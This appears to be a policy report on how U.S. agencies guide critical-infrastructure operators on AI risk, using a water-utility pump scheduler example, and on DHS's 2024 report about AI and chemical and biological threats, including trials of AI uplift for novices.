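Brown and Cox were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had defended expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it is the probability of an attack or of a natural disaster. Expected loss seems suitable for a first rough sort, and it is usually a better guide than impact alone. The problem arises when an agency spends its money according to the ranking and then treats the old probabilities as still valid. Cox instead proposes working out the attacker's best response to each possible defense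 before choosing among them. A small utility could not do this for every risk, but a sector agency could do it for a few important ones.

The criticism also applies unevenly to the three DHS categories. It is strongest for attacks by a patient state that studies its targets. Criminals who send the same kind of fraudulent message to thousands of utilities adapt too, but their success rates may be steady enough to estimate. The criticism hardly applies to failures in design and implementation, which involve no attacker. A hard freeze, for example, is no more likely to hit a grid because its forecasting model is poor. GAO's request was therefore most reasonable for this category, where the main obstacle is that few operators have kept records.

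Even a good estimate of risk is useful only if people can apply it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes a National Risk Index that rates communities' level of risk from natural disasters. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that the index does not help users such as emergency managers apply the information, and that the agency does not ask them whether it is useful.

### Estimating with little evidence

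A shortage of evidence is a separate problem from an adaptive attacker. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates it with a six-sided die. Someone who has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But the evidence guarantees only one in six, and the probability could be as high as four in six if all the unseen sides have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher figure plausibility, meaning what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Lohn's term for the difference between the two figures is ignorance.

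Reporting both belief and plausibility would have suited the sector assessments. Suppose the evidence gives 1% support to the claim that the attack on the treatment plant will happen this year and 79% to the claim that it won't, with the other 20% unknown. Belief is then 1% and plausibility 21%. If the utility treats these as limits on the likelihood, the level of risk is between 0.09 and 1.89. The faulty detector's 1.2 falls within that range, so nobody knows which risk is larger. An agency that reported only the 1% would have hidden this uncertainty. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on the likelihood, especially after an analyst has combined the judgments of experts who disagree.

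Lohn is mainly concerned with AI catastrophes that have never happened. He thinks standard probability often works for ordinary cyber intrusions, because they are common enough to produce statistics. Most attacks on a water utility are probably of this kind, but an AI system shutting down several sectors at once would not be.

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters estimated the chance that a state-linked group would use AI to disrupt critical infrastructure in any of 19 large countries before July 1, 2026. A two-hour outage was enough to count. Their final combined estimate was 4%, and the organizers ruled that no such attack had happened.

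The 4% is the last figure before the question closed, when an attacker had almost no time left, so it is not an estimate for the whole six months. We also can't judge a forecast from a single result, since even an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen. Within weeks, hackers were disrupting American water systems, allegedly on Iran's behalf, though it is unclear whether they used AI.

The forecast's rules are more useful than its result because they specify who must attack, how much AI must contribute, how long the disruption must last and by what date it must happen. Without such details, two forecasters who both say 4% may mean different things. The category "Attacks using AI" is too broad to have a likelihood, because it covers everything from one fraudulent email to a regional blackout. Before agencies could give DHS likelihoods, someone would have had to break each category into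 events about as specific as the forecast's.

### Scenarios instead of scores

An agency that can't estimate an event's probability can still imagine the event and work out what it would require. DHS had access to this kind of work in 2024. Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy of the research organization RAND studied AI and critical infrastructure for the department. According to NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), they considered both AI that monitors or controls infrastructure and AI used by adversaries. They examined how the technology, its market, the resources behind it, the legal obstacles and its accessibility would change over the next ten years, and which scenarios might follow. They drew on writing about smart cities, which use networked sensors and software to run public services.

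The scenarios combined threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, the same three factors as in the formula. An analyst who writes them as a story can show how one affects another without having to multiply them. For example, the attacker might find the remote connection closed and go elsewhere.

A story depends on assumptions about the technology. Gerstein and Leidy expected that AI would very likely still be narrow at the end of the ten years, with each system handling a limited range of tasks. That already looks doubtful. By May 2026, leading general-purpose systems could write software, analyze scientific material and help plan multi-step operations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). A planner who prepared only for narrow AI would be unprepared for the agents that now move from reconnaissance to writing attack code without changing tools.

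Later RAND work assumed less and produced useful recommendations that did not require a probability. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, accepted that nobody knew exactly what AI-enabled attacks would be able to do or when. They gave officials a set of questions to work through and recommended more wargames. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran exercises about a crisis involving advanced AI. Afterward, participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis began.

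An agency can't work out from scenarios how much to spend. Resilient infrastructure helps in almost any scenario, but a water utility could spend its entire budget on it. Vivid scenarios also get more attention than their likelihood warrants, so it is reasonable for the White House to want risk estimates that avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". But if officials apply that rule too strictly, they will exclude events that have no precedent, which may include some of the worst events involving AI.

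The two methods work better together. *Converging Risks* applies the three-factor formula to AI but treats it as a rule of thumb, because attackers adapt and AI can change all three factors at once. Because nobody can list everything advanced AI might do, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes alternating between inventing plausible disasters and estimating their losses and probabilities. A sector agency could do the same on a smaller scale, giving a range for each estimate instead of a single figure.

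The ranges could often stay wide. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. If the water utility is choosing only between its two risks and trusts its impact scores, it needs to know only whether the attack's likelihood is above or below about 13%. Learning whether the likelihood is 1% or 2% would not change its choice.

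## From category to safeguard: what operators and suppliers are asked to do

Once a utility has decided which risks matter most, it has to do something about them. DHS's guidelines divide this work into four functions, which DHS took from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In Industrial Cyber's account, they are:

- **Govern:** build an organization that takes ownership of safety and security outcomes.
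- **Map:** understand how the organization uses AI and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** find repeatable ways to assess and track the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks come first, then put safeguards in place and maintain them.

Govern applies throughout, and the other three are continuing processes. In Dark Reading's *Feds*, Malcolm Harkins of HiddenLayer, a company that manages AI risk, compared the functions to the chapters of a book. He thought the chapters were good, but that success would depend on how deeply an organization went into each.

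### A water utility buys a pump scheduler

A hypothetical water utility serves 50,000 people and spends $500,000 a year on electricity for its pumps. A supplier offers an AI model that forecasts water demand and decides when to pump, so the utility could fill its storage tank at night, when electricity is cheap, and let it drain during the day. The supplier runs the model in the cloud and promises to cut the electricity bill by 15%, or $75,000 a year.

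Governing starts before anyone signs a contract, when the general manager makes the head of operations responsible for the scheduler and sets a rule for each DHS category. The first rule, for attacks using AI, is that nobody may change a pump setting or a supplier's bank details based on an email or phone call alone. The second, for attacks targeting the scheduler, is that only two employees may change its settings or data. The third, for when the scheduler fails on its own, is that any operator on shift may switch it off without asking permission. This rule also helps during an attack, when the operator may not yet know the cause.

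To map the risks, the utility traces what the scheduler would connect to and finds a new link from the supplier's cloud service to the pump controller. Phil Tonkin of Dragos told Dark Reading that such links can carry risks even when the operator trusts the AI service, and advised monitoring all traffic in both directions. An intruder using AI could break into the supplier and come through the link, or send the utility a convincing message about an urgent update. An attacker could also target the scheduler with false tank readings. Even without an attacker, the scheduler could fail because the five years of records it learned from include no long heat wave.

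Mapping also shows whether the purchase is worthwhile. Suppose the model would save $75,000 a year and an ordinary timer would save $25,000, so the model is worth $50,000 a year more than the timer. The subscription costs $15,000 a year and the safeguards, including staff time, cost $20,000. That leaves a gain of $15,000 a year, so the utility buys the subscription.

To measure the risk of failure, the utility lets the scheduler make suggestions for 90 days while operators keep running the pumps themselves. Suppose none of the 90 schedules would have drained the tank too far. If each day has the same independent probability *p* of an unsafe schedule, the chance of 90 safe days in a row is

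(1 − *p*)^90

This is still 5% when *p* is 3.3%, so the trial cannot rule out about 12 unsafe days a year. If the utility has ten years of older records that the model was not trained on, it can replay those too. A perfect result over 3,650 days would lower the limit to about 0.08% a day, or roughly one unsafe schedule every three years. Older records are also more likely to include a heat wave, although the town may have grown since.

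The utility can also test its defenses against the two kinds of attack. It sends its staff fake messages that appear to come from the supplier and counts how many people call back to check. During the trial, it feeds the scheduler a false tank level and times how long the operators take to notice. It repeats all these tests after major updates.

Managing the risks means choosing safeguards. The town's water tank holds 3 million gallons. One morning the scheduler forecasts that the town will use 200,000 gallons an hour and leaves the pumps off for nine hours, which should leave 1.2 million gallons. But a heat wave begins that day, and the town uses 300,000 gallons an hour. After nine hours only 300,000 gallons would remain, which might not be enough to fight a large fire.

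A mechanical float switch that starts the pumps when the tank falls to 1 million gallons would turn them on after 6 hours and 40 minutes. The pumps deliver 400,000 gallons an hour, so the tank would begin to refill. The switch would work just as well if an attacker had caused the bad schedule by feeding the scheduler false data.

| Safeguard | Attack using AI | Attack targeting the scheduler | Failure of the scheduler |
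|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the supplier back on a known number | Helps | Helps against fake updates | No effect |
| Second login step for the supplier's remote access | Helps | Helps | No effect |
| Comparing the tank level with the flow in and out | Sometimes helps | Helps unless the attacker forges all the readings consistently | Helps if a sensor is faulty |
| Float switch | Helps if its wiring bypasses the pump controller | Helps | Helps |
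| Fixed pumping timetable, and practice in running the pumps by hand | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Testing on past heat waves | No effect | No effect | Helps |

If the utility has a tight budget, the float switch and the manual drills should come first, because they limit the damage whatever the cause. But they protect only the water supply and would not stop a fraudulent payment, so the utility still needs some narrower safeguards.

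### Duties for suppliers and others

A utility can't thoroughly test its supplier's model or guard the data center that runs it. On November 14, 2024, DHS published its voluntary *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, with recommendations for five groups. Baker McKenzie's *Setting the Standard* presents the recommendations in five areas: secure environments, responsible design, data governance, safe deployment, and monitoring. The examples below come from *Setting the Standard* and from summaries by two other law firms, Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster (2025). The last column applies them to the pump scheduler.

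| Group | Some of DHS's recommendations | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and compute providers | Vet suppliers, control access, create clear ways to report harmful activity | Warn the supplier about a break-in at the data center |
| AI developers | Test in normal and unusual conditions, let customers assess risks themselves, support independent assessments | Show the utility how the scheduler performs in a heat wave |
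| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep people involved in consequential decisions, plan for AI incidents, track and share performance data | Tell the supplier about unsafe schedules |
| Civil society, such as nonprofits, unions and universities | Help develop standards, support research, educate policymakers and the public | Publish independent tests of pump schedulers |
| Public sector | Advance standards through law and regulation, support safe adoption, respond to emergencies | Help utilities pay for training |

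DHS's definition of an AI developer includes a company that merely gives customers access to a model. The pump supplier is therefore a developer even if it rents the underlying model from another company. In that case, both companies have developers' duties, and the utility may know about only one of them.

The most useful recommendations concern the exchange of information. The utility needs the supplier's test results to map or measure the risks properly, and the supplier needs reports of failures from the utility in order to fix them. If the supplier refuses to share its results, the utility has only its contract to rely on. The duties also overlap. After a heat wave drained the tank, the utility could say the supplier should have tested for hot weather, and the supplier could say the utility should have evaluated the product for local conditions. Both would be right, and because the framework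 is voluntary, it cannot determine which of them pays.

The framework also ranks risks by scale. The lowest level is harm to a single asset, followed by harm to one sector, harm across sectors, and nationally significant harm. An empty tank in one town belongs at the lowest level, even if it empties every summer. If the supplier's faulty update emptied tanks in 50 towns, that would probably count as a sector risk. The ranking helps DHS decide where to focus, but it reflects only the scale and severity of harm, so a utility still has to estimate how likely each harm is.

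### The end of the AI Safety and Security Board

DHS developed the framework with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which it had announced in April 2024 to advise the secretary on AI in critical infrastructure (Department of Homeland Security, 2024). The board included government officials and leaders of AI companies, computing firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, said all 23 members supported the framework and that he expected them to put it into practice and persuade others to follow, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. He also said industry had been "intensely engaged". Industry's involvement probably made the recommendations more practical, and perhaps less demanding, since companies were helping to write their own duties.

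On January 20, 2025, 67 days after the framework came out, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships on DHS advisory committees, including the board's. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the move "brash and shortsighted" and urged the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint others. Noem instead abolished the board, effective March 7, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

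DHS intended the framework to be a living document, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). The companies can still follow it, but the group that helped write it is no longer there to revise it.

### Why small operators struggle

The pump scheduler looks much less attractive to a utility a tenth of the size. It would save $5,000 a year more than a timer, and the subscription might cost $1,500. But the safeguards, which are a float switch, a second login step and regular drills, cost nearly as much for a small utility as for a larger one. If they still cost $20,000 a year, the small utility loses $16,500 a year by buying the scheduler with them and gains $3,500 by buying it without them. It should keep the timer, but a manager under pressure to cut costs might well buy the scheduler and skip the safeguards.

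*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) reports on a June 2024 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown research center, for people from government, research, industry and five infrastructure sectors, including water. Small operators often lacked usable data, as well as money and skilled staff. Their equipment may be old or custom-built and produce little digital output, so a small utility might have no ten-year record to test a scheduler on. They also had less say in setting standards, which can lead to recommendations they cannot afford to follow.

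Large organizations often had difficulty deciding who was in charge of AI risk, which one participant described as a "hot potato" that executives toss to one another. A very small utility may have nobody to assign it to. In McKay (2026), *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, James Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, described local water facilities with about 12 employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time. For such organizations, Crichton and colleagues suggest giving responsibility for AI risk to an existing officer or board member.

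The utility's one part-time security person then has to work out which guidance applies. NIST alone has separate frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and privacy. The AI framework, unlike the other two, has no function for protective measures, so a utility that follows only that framework could miss basic security steps. Workshop participants said that even well-funded organizations found the combined recommendations burdensome and had little help deciding which to do first. DHS published its roles framework a month after the workshop report, and CISA and its partners added their principles for operational technology a year later. Each may be useful, but together they add to the guidance a small utility has to read.

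Operators also lacked a clear channel for reporting AI failures that involve no attack. If an AI scheduler nearly empties one town's water tank, the supplier's other customers may never hear about it. Crichton and colleagues suggest that the centers where sectors already share information about cyber threats could also handle AI failures, although a separate center might keep the existing ones from being overwhelmed.

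Sharing the work would reduce costs. The electricity industry already has a program in which cybersecurity staff help other companies in an emergency, and large operators can vet products for smaller ones. Suppose vetting the scheduler accounts for $10,000 of the small utility's $20,000, and 20 utilities split that part. Each then pays $10,500 for safeguards but still loses $7,000 a year on the scheduler. The utility in this example would still need a subsidy, or a simpler product that comes with its own safeguards.

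Microsoft, which sells AI and cloud services, funded the workshop, and one of its employees co-wrote the report. Complaints about burdensome guidance suit Microsoft, which might prefer lighter rules. But the report also recommends that AI developers disclose more about their training data and test results, which is less convenient for the company.

### The case for voluntary guidance

Mayorkas hoped that wide adoption of the framework would help delay or prevent premature regulation that could "suffocate our inventiveness", according to Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*. This argument has some force because AI changes quickly. A law that copied DHS's April 2024 list of attacks on AI systems would have left out prompt injection, and utilities might have spent their money complying with it.

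Operators in heavily regulated sectors are also used to pass-or-fail requirements. Crichton and colleagues point out that such requirements suit AI poorly because a model's output is probabilistic. No trial could prove, for example, that the pump scheduler will never drain the tank.

But a regulator could require the float switch. An inspector can check in minutes whether it works, and the rule would not go out of date when the supplier changes its model. The same is true of a rule requiring a utility to be able to deliver water with its AI switched off. Rapid change is a good argument against detailed rules about models, but a much weaker one against rules about backup systems. DHS itself left room for regulation, since the framework recommends that the public sector use law to advance standards.

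Voluntary guidance works best when the organization that pays for a safeguard also benefits from it. The pump supplier would have to pay for heat-wave tests, but the town would suffer most if its tank ran empty. Small utilities usually can't make the tests a condition of buying, as large ones can. Voluntary documents also become outdated, and nobody is required to replace them.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure as high-risk, and legally requires risk assessment, traceable results and human oversight for it, as Morrison Foerster explains. Some pump schedulers may not count as safety components. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 at the earliest, according to *The National Law Review*.

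No public count seems to exist of how many American operators or suppliers have adopted the 2024 guidelines or the roles framework. The available evidence shows only who endorsed or circulated them. The board's members supported the framework, and Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, called it "a powerful tool" in IBM's *DHS*. WaterISAC passed it on to water utilities within a week. In January 2025 Morrison Foerster thought the framework's recommendations might become industry standard.

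Uptake would be hard to measure anyway, because many of the recommendations are ordinary good practice. A utility with an incident response plan may have written it years before DHS recommended one. A better test would be whether operators have an inventory of their AI systems, since few would have made one without prompting. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 3, 2026) concludes that the use of AI in infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks. That would be expected if few operators had adopted the safeguards, but it could also happen if many had and AI use grew faster.

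### NIST's planned profile and CISA's smaller role

NIST is working on guidance that could reduce the confusion. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated April 7, outlines a profile that would adapt NIST's AI framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would align definitions from different fields, take account of old equipment and limited resources, and help operators tell suppliers what they need. Two of the note's examples fit the pump scheduler well. One is a monitoring system that watches for conditions outside those in which it has proved reliable, such as a heat wave. The other is an optimization system that alerts a person when conditions turn bad and loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once.

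The planned profile mainly concerns AI that operators adopt, so it would help more with AI failures and attacks on AI systems than with attacks that use AI. NIST invited operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and take part in discussions, according to its *Concept Note* page, but does not seem to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. In September, it released a draft update of its general *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which gives more attention to water systems and was open for comment until November 30. NIST did not mention AI among the changes it announced.

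Operators can get less help from CISA in applying any of this than they could in 2024. The agency has lost about a third of its staff, McKay reports, and in late August 2026 it dropped six types of cybersecurity assessment that its regional staff had offered infrastructure operators for free. CISA said it was eliminating redundant services. Nick Andersen, its acting director, said hundreds of new employees would soon join, but the White House's proposed budget for 2027 would give the agency $386 million less than it had in 2025. CISA's October strategy includes a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*), so more of them may change.

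The White House has meanwhile taken over some of the work of dealing with operators. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents in their infrastructure (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). On October 4, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's dealings with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups, which are three of the five groups in the roles framework (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA was still missing from public discussions of the task force in November, although it continues to publish technical advice. A White House task force may be able to arrange meetings with the heads of AI companies, but it is less likely to check on site whether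 a small town's pumps still run with the scheduler switched off.

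## The report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

Executive Order 14110 also required the companion report on AI and CBRN threats, which DHS addressed to President Biden. The report had to cover which AI models might add to these threats and what the government should do about them.

DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report. The office trained and equipped police, health officials and other parts of DHS to detect such weapons before anyone could use them. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led the office, said on a Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, and to allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and universities. The staff then circulated their findings repeatedly among federal agencies.

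The office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, according to MeriTalk. At first DHS published only a fact sheet. Callahan said in FedScoop's *DHS official* that the president's advisers recommended releasing the whole report, and DHS did so on June 21.

While it was writing the report, the office was at risk of closing because Congress had not yet extended it. Callahan said the report showed the office's value. The risk of closing gave the office a reason to exaggerate the threat, but she described the report as "clear eyed and not alarmist" and said that working on it had left her less worried about AI.

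### Why it concentrates on chemical and biological threats

In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, an interview for the news site GZERO, Nover asked Callahan which of the four threats was most urgent. She said the report concentrated on chemical and biological threats because AI had advanced further in those fields and some AI models had already taken in chemical and biological formulas. Radiological and nuclear research is more often on closed or classified networks, where a company collecting training data from the web cannot reach it.

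The Department of Energy, which specializes in nuclear matters, was preparing its own classified report on AI and nuclear threats. Callahan's office left that subject to the department.

The choice reflects which dangers AI might affect soonest. Callahan did not claim that a chemical attack would be worse than a nuclear one, and she described all such attacks as low-probability and high-impact.

### Lower barriers and uneven safeguards

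The report's main claim is that AI will make chemistry and biology easier for everyone, including people who want to do harm. Publicly available models could already help scientists design molecules and understand how toxins act on the body, according to Axios's *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*. But some chemical and biological models failed often, produced made-up results or relied on doubtful data, though Callahan's office expected them to become more accurate.

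In July 2024 Callahan said AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat. In her interview with FedScoop, she repeated a common comparison of ChatGPT to an undergraduate biology student on the user's shoulder, who might later become a graduate student. She thought someone might be able to turn such help into something physical within three to five years (2027 to 2029), though she hoped it would still be hard.

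She was relatively calm mainly because physical production is difficult. A person with a plan still has to get from "ideation to execution", as she told Nover, and that takes many steps. The report calls the boundary between digital plans and laboratory work the "digital-to-physical frontier".

Callahan's office was more concerned about weaknesses in regulation. It pointed to known limits in the rules on biological and chemical security, and to the lack of an overall legal framework for AI research. Callahan told Nover that she would have liked to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the lapsed federal security rules for chemical plants. But she wanted to start with existing laws, such as those on export controls, foreign investment and intellectual property, before seeking new ones. These laws can influence companies and universities, but intellectual property law is unlikely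 to deter someone planning a mass poisoning.

The report also found that developers approached safety in different ways. They had all promised the White House in 2023 to examine high-risk threats, but some hired chemists and biologists, others relied on their ordinary security staff, and some asked DHS to look at their models.

Callahan had seen something similar in the early 2000s, when she worked with companies on the self-regulation of online advertising. They made the same voluntary promises, interpreted them differently, and ended up in what she called a "race to the bottom". For AI, she proposed giving developers common standards. But she said the advertising scheme had lacked real enforcement, which common standards would not provide. She thought a company that broke its promises might face civil penalties under existing law, but did not say which law.

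### Pathway defeat

Callahan told Nover that the aim was "pathway defeat". An attack takes several stages, and the government and its partners can try to stop the attacker at any of them, for example by keeping him from learning something dangerous or by catching him later when he tries to buy materials.

Suppose an attacker has to get the knowledge, obtain the materials, make the weapon and deliver it, and each stage stops half of the attackers who reach it. One in 16 then succeeds. If AI gives everyone the knowledge, one in eight succeeds. Even if the government can't fix the AI models, it can restore the original odds by tightening control of the materials so that a quarter of attackers get them instead of half.

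This arithmetic assumes that an attacker who fails at a stage gives up or gets caught. If he can try again, a barrier that stops half of all attempts will stop only one in 32 attackers who make five independent attempts. A chatbot's refusal may be a barrier of this kind, since the user can rephrase the question or try another model. A supplier who reports a strange order to the FBI, however, can end the whole plan.

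The stages are also linked, because a trained chemist will find several of them easier than a beginner would. A government with its own laboratories may pass most of them without meeting these barriers. Pathway defeat is therefore probably most useful against individuals and small groups.

### The recommendations

The report's recommendations cover most of these stages. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* is the fullest press account, and MeriTalk lists several more recommendations.

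| Where they act | What Callahan's office recommended |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Keep the most dangerous chemical and biological data out of public databases that AI could learn from, or protect them; check who uses high-risk databases |
| AI models | Agree on test questions and on which answers are too dangerous; have outsiders test models before release; report hazards found later; protect model weights from theft |
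| Specialized design tools | Set higher standards for access to software that designs biological molecules or plans chemical production |
| Laboratories and suppliers | Have laboratories consider making one official responsible for the digital-to-physical frontier; protect people who report problems |
| Government | Share information on AI-related threats with state and local officials; agree on what to classify; add AI to national biodefense plans |

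Restricting data works best for information that is not yet public. Callahan acknowledged that information already on the internet would be very hard to protect. She was more hopeful about protecting valuable scientific databases that require a subscription, whose owners could verify customers' identities, as banks do. Most honest researchers would lose some time to these checks, but they would keep their access.

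A detailed public list of dangerous answers for testing models could help an attacker, so the office recommended training evaluators who had passed background checks or held security clearances. Callahan expected the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Department of Commerce, to turn the government's expertise into guidance for developers that did not reveal dangerous instructions. She wanted developers to test their own models against common benchmarks and outsiders to do additional testing, rather than have the government probe private models itself.

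FedScoop found it unclear how the government would define an "unacceptably dangerous" response. Defining one is difficult because a harmless answer may become dangerous when a user combines it with ten others, so a test that scores each answer separately could miss the problem. Callahan told FedScoop that generative AI might assemble scattered information into a "mosaic".

For laboratories and suppliers, the office proposed a "safe harbor" that would protect people who report a danger from prosecution. Callahan wanted it to cover people who created a new threat by accident, as well as those who noticed someone else's suspicious work. Without such protection, a scientist who made a frightening mistake might hide it. She told Nover that the protection might require a change in regulation, so it was one of the few proposals for which existing policy tools might not be enough.

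### The trial with 153 novices

Researchers have since tested how much "uplift" AI gives people doing such work, meaning how much more they can do with an AI system than with other available resources, such as a search engine. A chatbot that repeats what anyone can find in a textbook provides little uplift.

The earliest results were consistent with Callahan's "not yet". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, attack plans made with a language model were about as workable as those made without one. But both studies tested only planning, not whether anyone could carry out the work.

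*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the physical work directly. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, working on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

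The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on the cell culture task (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

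Only nine people in the trial succeeded, too few to show much about what helped them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an improvement that large.

The researchers got a more sensitive estimate by combining the results of all five tasks, although they chose this analysis after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

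The participants' experience suggests why AI didn't help more. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words. On one difficult task the models often gave wrong details, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

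These results support Callahan's view that physical work is a barrier, but about one beginner in 15 still completed the core tasks with only the internet, eight weeks and a good laboratory. A real attacker would also have to find the laboratory and materials, and connect the separate steps into a whole. The trial left all of that out, so it provides little evidence about the stages where suppliers and police might stop someone.

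The trial is also weak evidence about the AI models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, after four hours of training in using them. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues point out that newer models built for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and they warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

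The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers that would welcome a finding of little uplift, helped fund the trial. The Forum advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main test before the trial began.

### Larger gains on a computer

AI seems to help novices much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of such tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review. That could mean a rise from 5% to 21%, which would leave most answers wrong, or from 20% to 83%.

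Still, 4.16 is well above the highest value in Hong and colleagues' plausible range. One figure measures accuracy and the other measures success at laboratory tasks, so we can't divide one by the other to calculate how much protection the laboratory provides. But together they suggest, as the report did in 2024, that AI is advancing fastest on the digital side of the frontier.

According to the review, users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial's results for the average beginner are a poor guide to how much AI would help the few people who could come closest to succeeding.

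Skilled researchers can now use specialized AI tools to design viruses and digital versions of toxins. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes an experiment in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The journal *Science* published the experiment in August 2026. Earlier, Microsoft researchers used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing detection systems missed, and then patched the gaps. That is a good example of pathway defeat, because the defenders repaired a later barrier after AI had weakened an earlier one.

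Machines could also come to supply some of the manual skill that the novices lacked. The review reports that AI agents have beaten the median human expert on computer-based tests that included laboratory automation, and companies are trying to automate real laboratories. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, told the Post that the ultimate fears were "a ways out" and that there was time to prepare. Her view is consistent with Callahan's range of 2027 to 2029 only if "a ways out" means a few years at most.

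### Developers' thresholds

Developers use their own criteria to decide when a model has become dangerous. OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "high" if it could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". By the summer of 2025, its researchers thought they were close to that level. The company briefed the Trump administration and invited more than 50 government experts to a meeting about using its systems for biological defense.

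OpenAI's definition is about uplift, since it compares the danger with a model to the danger that already exists. But the word "significantly" is open to interpretation. One company could reasonably call it significant to make a laboratory task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, or to quadruple a beginner's accuracy on a computer. Another could disagree about the first. OpenAI also wrote the definition and judges its own models by it. Callahan's office wanted common thresholds to solve this problem.

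In 2026, the leading American developers block many questions about risky biological research and offer some of their more capable systems only to trusted partners. But researchers complained that Anthropic's biological safeguards on its most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in August. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this change corrected excessive caution or reduced safety.

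The safeguards also vary between models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the same kinds of protection. OpenAI competes with the developers of these models, so it has an interest in saying this. If OpenAI is right, an attacker can avoid the strictest safeguards by choosing a different model.

Callahan told Nover in 2024 that open models were not the focus of her report, and that what a model contained mattered more than whether it was open. This judgment has held up less well than some of her others, because developers' safeguards do little to restrain someone who runs an open-weight model. Her point about content still applies, since a model trained without the most dangerous information would be safer to release, whether open or closed.

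Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that the country needs clear triggers for action before a crisis. With a trigger, unlike with a developer's threshold, the government would decide in advance what to do if a model passed a certain test.

### Harvard's wider plan

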